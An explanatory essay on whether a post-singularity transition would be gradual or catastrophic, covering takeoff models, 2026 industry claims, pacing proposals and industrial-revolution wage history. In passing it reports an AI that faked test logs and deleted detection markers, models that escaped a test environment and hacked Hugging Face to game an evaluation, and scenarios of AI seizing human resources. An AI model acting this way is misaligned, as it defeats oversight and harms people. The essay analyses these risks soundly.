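# Could a post-singularity world arrive gradually and painlessly, or would humans be used as fuel?

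## The singularity and two pictures of what follows it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence drives change so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Most accounts of it depend on superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes.

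What a superintelligence would do with its abilities depends on its aims. An AI is misaligned if its aims differ from what its makers and users intended, and AI alignment is the attempt to make them match. Minor cases of misalignment already exist. Fortune (2025) described an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, in which researchers tried to stop the program from faking test logs. In some runs it removed the markers they used to detect the fakes, although the prompt explicitly told it not to. The researchers caught this easily because they had a record of every code change and the program could not alter it, but overseers can't count on having such a record for a system much cleverer than they are.

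### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

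In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its name and its reputation for being unforeseeable. He credited an earlier use of the word to John von Neumann, who seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would leave humans roughly where animals are now, and forecasts based on human models would stop working.

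Vinge thought the world after the singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he wrote that it "may not be the scariest possibility", and he asked readers to think of the different ways humans relate to animals. People pamper some, farm others, and destroy the habitats of others without much thought. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, but he worried that a superhuman system would still have many uses for minds of about human ability and would run them as components. Some might only do signal processing. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would count as mental illness today. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing left to what people now call human.

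The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit premises. He first separated three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, for Chalmers, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it reaches infinity. The strict sense comes from supposing that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

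He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
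4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a decision not to proceed, or active prevention. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. So a person can accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

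The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, whereas machine learning probably is. The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on a more doubtful assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. But Chalmers allows that returns may diminish. If a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Good's reasoning does not settle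 which case applies, because that depends on how hard the design problems become.

Scholars also disagree about whether intelligence has a scale at all. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers's answer to this sort of objection is that the argument needs only some capacity that improves the ability to produce more of itself, such as programming skill, and a correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about. He admits that whether the correlation holds is a substantive question, and that it is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Even if every premise holds, the argument establishes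 that machines would become very capable but leaves open what would happen to people.

### The two pictures

In the gentle picture, superintelligence arrives in steps. People get used to each new ability, find other things to do as machines take over their old jobs, and end up richer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended a version of this in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". In August 2026 he added a reason to expect gradual change, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He had expected much more disruption soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but was wrong because "the economy just has so much inertia". He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, which he thinks will make the transition "smoother and slower". This inertia slows the spread of AI through the economy, but it doesn't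 necessarily slow improvements in AI's abilities in the laboratory.

The other picture is the fuel scenario, in which AI systems consume human bodies, or the matter, energy and land that keep humans alive, for their own ends. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", the Singularity Institute, a research group since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this would not require any hatred of people, because humans need scarce resources to survive and a machine with other plans could need the same ones. *Why we need friendly AI* adds that such an AI would correctly recognise that people do not want to give up their resources, and would therefore treat them as a threat to its goals. In the most extreme version, the machines take human bodies too, because bodies are made of usable atoms.

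These look like rival forecasts, but they mostly answer different questions. The gentle picture is chiefly about pace and the fuel scenario is about who ends up with what, so in principle both could come true, one after the other. It helps to ask four things separately:

- How fast does the change come?
- Who suffers on the way?
- Who holds the resources at the end?
- What use do the holders make of humans?

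Answering any one of these questions leaves the others largely open. A transition is painless if no large group suffers serious uncompensated loss, however fast it happens. The resources could end up with people in general, with a small group of owners, or with the machines. Whether humans would be used needs a separate question because, in Vinge's bad case of captive minds, something like humanity survives and the horror is what it is used for.

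A slow change can look tolerable from year to year and still end fatally. Automation could take one occupation after another over sixty years, never fast enough to cause a crisis. Vinge expected productive work to become the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and he repeated a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

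A fast change can end well. Vinge thought the singularity would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, but he also described a good version of it. In that version, humans become their own successors, immortality is within reach of minds that keep growing, and those who stay as they are receive "benign treatment". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one, and both involve a "fairly rapid" rise. Speed does not determine the result, but it does affect the odds, since a mistake in a fast takeoff leaves little time for repairs.

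### The claim that it has begun

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began using the word to describe the present. In May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity". Altman went further in a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He predicted that it would be "hugely positive" for the world. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to do better on an evaluation. Elon Musk replied to a post about that incident and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity".

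Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". The philosopher Nick Bostrom said that people might not be able to tell when they had entered the singularity, just as a traveller falling into a black hole would not notice crossing the point of no return. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but said that current systems cannot learn continually, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

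The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint is fair, since *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides a singularity claim into a quantity, accelerating growth in it, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Marcus went through the available definitions himself. If the singularity means technology growing beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off, and a human at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If it means humans merging with computers, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts for about 2045, that has not happened. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, and by his count current systems could do at most two.

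Altman's version is harder to test because hardly any observation would count against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman describes the transformation as beginning while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so each new capability could be taken as another sign of it.

The argument resumed in November after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the 20th that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) gives Musk's response two days later as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Bauschard's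 *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) sides with Musk on the larger question, but a week later even it called the proof "claimed". A correct proof would show extraordinary ability in mathematics, but not the ability across nearly every mental task that superintelligence requires.

Forecasts moved in the same month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, whereas Marcus had said in the summer that it would most likely not arrive this decade. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the research firm METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year before. The difference came from the AI getting better at helping Anthropic improve its models, not from extra computing power. The AI Futures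 Project, a forecasting group, cited this when it brought its own timeline forward by five months, and its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months". METR's estimate is weak evidence for a date because it covers only one company and some benchmarks. But unlike a mathematical proof, it bears directly on the feedback that Good described.

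## What a gradual transition means and whether to expect one

A transition is gradual if the takeoff is slow enough for people and institutions to respond to each stage before the next one arrives. This depends on how fast society responds as well as how fast the machines improve, so no fixed number of years makes a transition gradual. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years to get from proposal to law. At that pace, a legislature could keep up with a takeoff whose stages lasted ten years each, but not one whose stages lasted six months.

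A takeoff could be gradual because something in the technology or the economy slows it whatever anyone wants, or because people decide to slow it. In 2025 the optimists mostly expected technical or economic limits to keep it gradual. By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for a decision to slow it.

### Altman's premises

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He does not set the essay out as an argument, but its conclusion needs five premises:

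1. Progress follows one smooth curve, so change comes in steps that people can get used to.
2. People can adapt to almost anything, including the loss of whole classes of jobs.
3. AI makes the world richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.
4. Developers solve the alignment problem.
5. Superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available, and no person, company or country holds too much of it.

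Altman presents the last two as the best path forward but does not predict that anyone will follow it. In April, he repeated in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that a good outcome is "not guaranteed".

*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responds to the essay almost line by line. He complains that its plan for alignment amounts to "solve alignment", with no hint that this might be hard. He also thinks the fourth and fifth premises conflict. Altman wants AI systems to act on what humanity collectively wants in the long term, but he also wants individual users to have a lot of freedom in using them. Some users will want things that humanity collectively does not, and Altman leaves it to "society" to set the bounds.

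The claim that the transition will be gradual rests on the first premise. Altman's evidence is how ordinary the change had felt so far. He asks readers to compare how wild a description of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years in between were actually like. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

Zvi replies that this is the calm before the storm, or "how exponentials work". The world would become strange only once a superintelligence exists, so it can still look normal when one is close. He also doubts that people have got used to the AI they already have. He thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy and don't know what it can do, so 2025 was calm partly because people were using so little of the technology. Altman's forecast that people will still love their families and swim in lakes amounts to little more than a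 forecast that they will be alive, since people did both in 1000 BCE.

### The mathematics of a smooth curve

Zvi is right that five uneventful years are weak evidence, and some simple mathematics explains why. Let y be any quantity that measures progress, such as world output or the efficiency of AI software. If y grows at a constant percentage rate, then

dy/dt = a·y

and y doubles every (ln 2)/a years for as long as the growth lasts. An exponential like this looks the same from every point on it. The next ten doublings will multiply y by 1,024, which looks vertical from where the observer stands, and ten doublings ago y was about a thousandth of its present size, which looks flat. An observer ten doublings later sees exactly the same shape. Altman writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and for an exponential that is correct. But it is correct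 at every date, so it gives no information about whether the next stretch will be manageable. It also fits badly with his claim that humanity is "past the event horizon", because an exponential has no special moment to pass.

Growth that feeds on itself behaves differently. Suppose the percentage rate itself rises as y rises:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+e), with e above 0

Starting from y₀, the solution is y(t) = y₀·(1 − e·a·y₀^e·t)^(−1/e), which reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(e·a·y₀^e). Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before it, so the total time for all the doublings is finite. Chalmers's strict singularity, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, is the case e = 1.

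In a milder example, the first doubling takes 4 years and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an e of about 0.51. All the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13.3 years.

| Doubling | Length | Years elapsed at its end | Size of y (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.0 years | 4.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2.8 years | 6.8 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.0 years | 8.8 | 8 |
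| 4th | 1.4 years | 10.1 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.0 year | 11.1 | 32 |
| 10th | 2 months | 13.0 | 1,024 |
| 20th | under 2 days | 13.3 | about 1 million |

Nothing real becomes infinite. The equation means that growth speeds up until something it leaves out, such as energy or raw materials, runs short.

This curve is smooth all the way to its end, and for years it is hard to tell from a harmless one, such as a steady exponential that doubles every 4 years. After 4 years both stand at 2. After 8 years the steady curve has reached 4 and the self-feeding one about 6, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. After 12 years the steady curve has reached 8 and the self-feeding one nearly 90.

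So the first premise, as Altman states it, is too weak for his purpose. He needs the growth rate to stay roughly constant, and his own essay gives reasons to doubt that it will. He calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. He adds that revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and that robots may soon build other robots and the factories that make them. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". A decade's work in a month is 120 times the old pace. At that rate, researchers would do 360 years' worth of work in the time it took to pass a law that needed three years.

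### Slow and fast takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for people to found new institutions and train experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people have time to react but perhaps not to work out what they are dealing with. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and its outcome depends entirely on people's preparations beforehand.

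Bostrom's classes depend on knowing when AI reaches human level, which people may never agree on. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At its current growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

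A takeoff can be slow in Christiano's sense without being gradual. If y in the worked example is world output, the example counts as slow on Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling comes at the start and the first one-year doubling runs from year 10 to year 11. Bostrom would probably have to class the same path as moderate. Governments would have six years between the four-year and one-year doublings, and only the first doubling in the table lasts longer than the AI Act took to pass.

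Christiano expected his slow version because, before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, and people will already be using that one to speed things up. The standard reply is that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans have changed the planet vastly more, so a modest improvement in a mind can sometimes greatly increase its effects. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are trying to build useful machines and will pick up the partial gains on the way. That seems a good answer for abilities that people can measure and sell, but it is less convincing for abilities that developers are not looking for. It also supports the claim that progress will be continuous more than any claim about its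 pace.

### When research on AI speeds itself up

Whether the growth rate rises depends partly on how much harder AI research gets as it advances. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider a company whose AI systems do all of its research while its stock of chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

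Their result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates without any new hardware if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

The connection with the growth equation takes two steps. Write A for software efficiency and R for cumulative research, so that A is proportional to R^r. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows at a rate proportional to A. Putting the two together gives

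dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − 1/r)

which is the self-feeding equation with e = 1 − 1/r. At r = 2 each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, almost exactly as in the worked example. At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last. This also sharpens Chalmers's point about diminishing returns. Ideas can get steadily harder to find and progress can still speed up, provided that the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

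Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software had improved in the past with how quickly research effort had grown, and thought an r above 1 was plausible. Such estimates are rough because they come from years in which researchers were also getting more chips, so it is hard to separate the effect of extra thinking from that of extra experiments. If new ideas mainly require large experiments, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The acceleration could then fail to start, or could stop early, even with excellent AI researchers.

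### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that the transition will naturally be gradual. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate processes that move at different speeds. A laboratory can invent a better method in months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and firms then have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it.

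Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as one precedent. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow AI adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, however quickly benchmark scores rise.

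This is a serious reason to expect slow economic change, and Altman later made a similar point about the economy's inertia. But it applies only to AI that reaches the world through customers. The feedback that Eth and Davidson describe happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also didn't need anyone to adopt them first. And if robots do learn to build robots, their owners could set up new industries beside the old ones without persuading existing firms to reorganise.

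Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that AI often has to learn from real use. Self-driving cars, for example, improved only as fast as companies could safely put them on roads. The argument is strong for driving and surgery but weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer itself. AI research involves both kinds of work, so its pace inside the laboratories has to be measured and can't be inferred from this argument alone.

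### Measuring the pace

One popular measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its later updates gave a shorter doubling time for recent models. This trend is limited evidence for Altman's smooth exponential, because the tasks are mostly software tasks with clear scoring, and succeeding half of the time is not good enough for most jobs. METR also cannot reliably measure a horizon longer than the longest tasks in its collection, so the measure becomes less reliable as models improve.

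The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group found that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. It is less clear whether public models have accelerated again since then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a constant rate of progress with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos.

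The more direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey because of its small sample and how the company framed the questions. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace, although according to Zvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

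METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the estimate that led forecasters to revise their forecasts in November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it, examining data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index put the figure since October 2025 at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

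*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. Outsiders can't settle how large the speed-up is, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

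If the finding is even roughly right, it is evidence against a constant growth rate, at least for one company over one year. It does not show that the rate will keep rising, because a single step up to a faster exponential would look the same as the start of a continuing rise. METR found that AI's contribution had been growing and saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment, and it said it had no confidence in its conclusion about them.

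Other dramatic-looking figures are poor guides to the pace of research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since the employees were answering informal Slack polls, and faster individuals do not make a company faster in the same proportion. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI wrote all of it instantly, she would finish her projects only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, has worked through this kind of bottleneck and says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

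Revenue can also mislead because the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even when none of them is growing faster than before. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. This looks like growth feeding on itself, but OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5 times a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, and can never grow faster than tenfold a year.

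The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that AI is speeding up AI research somewhat, but it is unclear how much or for how long. It is therefore unwise to count on takeoff being gradual on its own.

### Slowing down by decision

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar view in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal that nobody had set them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

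Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so using the extra time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models he thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

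- Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman said he agreed, and Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, supported the call, but Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump did not. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how monitoring must improve before they pass each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

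Both chief executives published more specific proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He instead outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

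The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help make future models more capable. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January.

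A waiting period would remove the infinity from the growth equation. The doublings reach infinity at a finite date only because each one can immediately use the gains from the last. If researchers always work with a model that is at least 60 days old, what they can do in any 60-day window depends on a level of ability that is already fixed, so growth stays finite. It can still become extremely fast, however, so we can infer little from this about how much time the waiting period would give us.

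*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is so short because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Four months is about a third of the shorter period that Amodei had hoped for in September. If the ratio of delay to waiting time stayed the same, a full year's delay would take a waiting period of nearly six months, but the ratio may not hold for longer waits. These figures depend on one takeoff model, but the reason the delay is so short would apply in most others.

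Enforcement is a separate difficulty. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. In October, before selling shares to the public, the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. Amodei would answer that this is what the evaluators are for. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes them but reports that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, to protect trade secrets. The pause also deliberately allows smaller-scale research to continue, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains.

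In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

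This goes well beyond Altman's position of June 2025, when he ended the earlier essay with the hope that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a later post in which he wrote that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's statement applies this even to a perfectly aligned system. If that is right, solving the alignment problem would not be enough for a gentle transition, and the argument for one needs a limit on capability as well as the fourth premise.

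To measure models against such a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity is useful for comparing models because developers can compute it precisely and it tends to improve as models become more capable. It is much less suitable for comparing models with people. Language models have long been better than humans at predicting the next word, including models that nobody would call intelligent, so a perplexity score does not show how far a system has surpassed human understanding. The proposal also leaves open who would choose the limit. Altman says society will have to, and calls his plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. In its earlier statement *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI,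 but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Both companies want their rivals to work under the same rules. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. UA.News reports that Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else would make every company comply. Neither proposal had legal force when it was published, and the 14-day wait bound only the company that had chosen it.

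## What a painless transition would require

### What counts as pain

A slow takeoff gives people time to respond, but it can still hurt them badly. Judging whether a transition is painless requires deciding which losses are serious and what would compensate for them.

Average income is a poor test of whether a transition is painless. If AI raised the incomes of 90 out of 100 equally paid people by 30% and halved the incomes of the other ten, the average would still rise by 22%. A better test is to compare the lives of identifiable people, such as call-centre workers or the residents of a town with one large employer, before and after the transition. The threshold for serious harm is partly a matter of judgement, but almost everyone would agree that permanently losing a quarter of one's income meets it and that having to learn new software does not.

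Whether a transition counts as painless also depends on whether people are compared with how they were before or with how they would have been without AI. A typist who loses her job is worse off than she was last year. A graduate who never finds the job he would have found without AI has lost nothing he had, so he is worse off only by the second comparison. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same events.

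A worker who is unemployed only briefly can lose more pay than one who is unemployed for years. Someone who spends two years out of work and then returns to her old wage loses two years' pay. If another worker finds a job within a week but earns 15% less for 30 years, he loses four and a half years' pay, though he never appears in the unemployment figures.

A painless transition would have to compensate the people who lose from it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation. Almost any technology that raises output meets that standard, including one that leaves the losers with nothing. Even when compensation is paid, it can't make up for some losses, such as an early death.

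### Engels' pause

Altman's case for a gentle transition assumes that people can adapt to almost anything. The usual evidence is the industrial revolution, when machines destroyed whole trades but the displaced workers' descendants became far richer. *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), measures how long that took. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

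Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but the average real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The worst stretch was in the middle, as Allen's annual growth rates show:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
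| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages in 1840 would have been about 30% higher if they had kept pace with output from 1780. By 1900 they had nearly caught up, but too late for someone who started work at 15 in 1800 and was 45 before the average wage began to rise.

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that wage inequality increased between 1770 and 1840 while the average wage stayed flat. A flat average alone doesn't show that anyone earned less than before, but if some wages rose while the average did not, others must have fallen. The best-known case is the handloom weavers, who had to compete with the power loom.

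Allen explains both the pause and its end with a single model. The new inventions required a lot of capital for machines, and for housing and infrastructure in the growing cities. Capital was scarce, so its owners could charge more for it, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. The owners invested part of their profits. By the middle of the century they had built enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on higher productivity also raised wages.

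Population growth was part of the cause. When Allen ran his model without it, the lag in wages almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. AI could have a similar effect even in rich countries, where population growth is now slow. In Allen's model, technology that makes each worker more productive affects capital in the same way as extra workers do, and a company that runs a million copies of an AI worker is adding to the labour force.

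Other historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the series Allen uses, so workers gained more than anyone else. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) accepts that output per worker outpaced what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if food and other things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. Wages then remain the same share of sales revenue, but that share buys less. Using the prices of the time, Allen himself estimates that labour's share fell only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, much less than in his main series.

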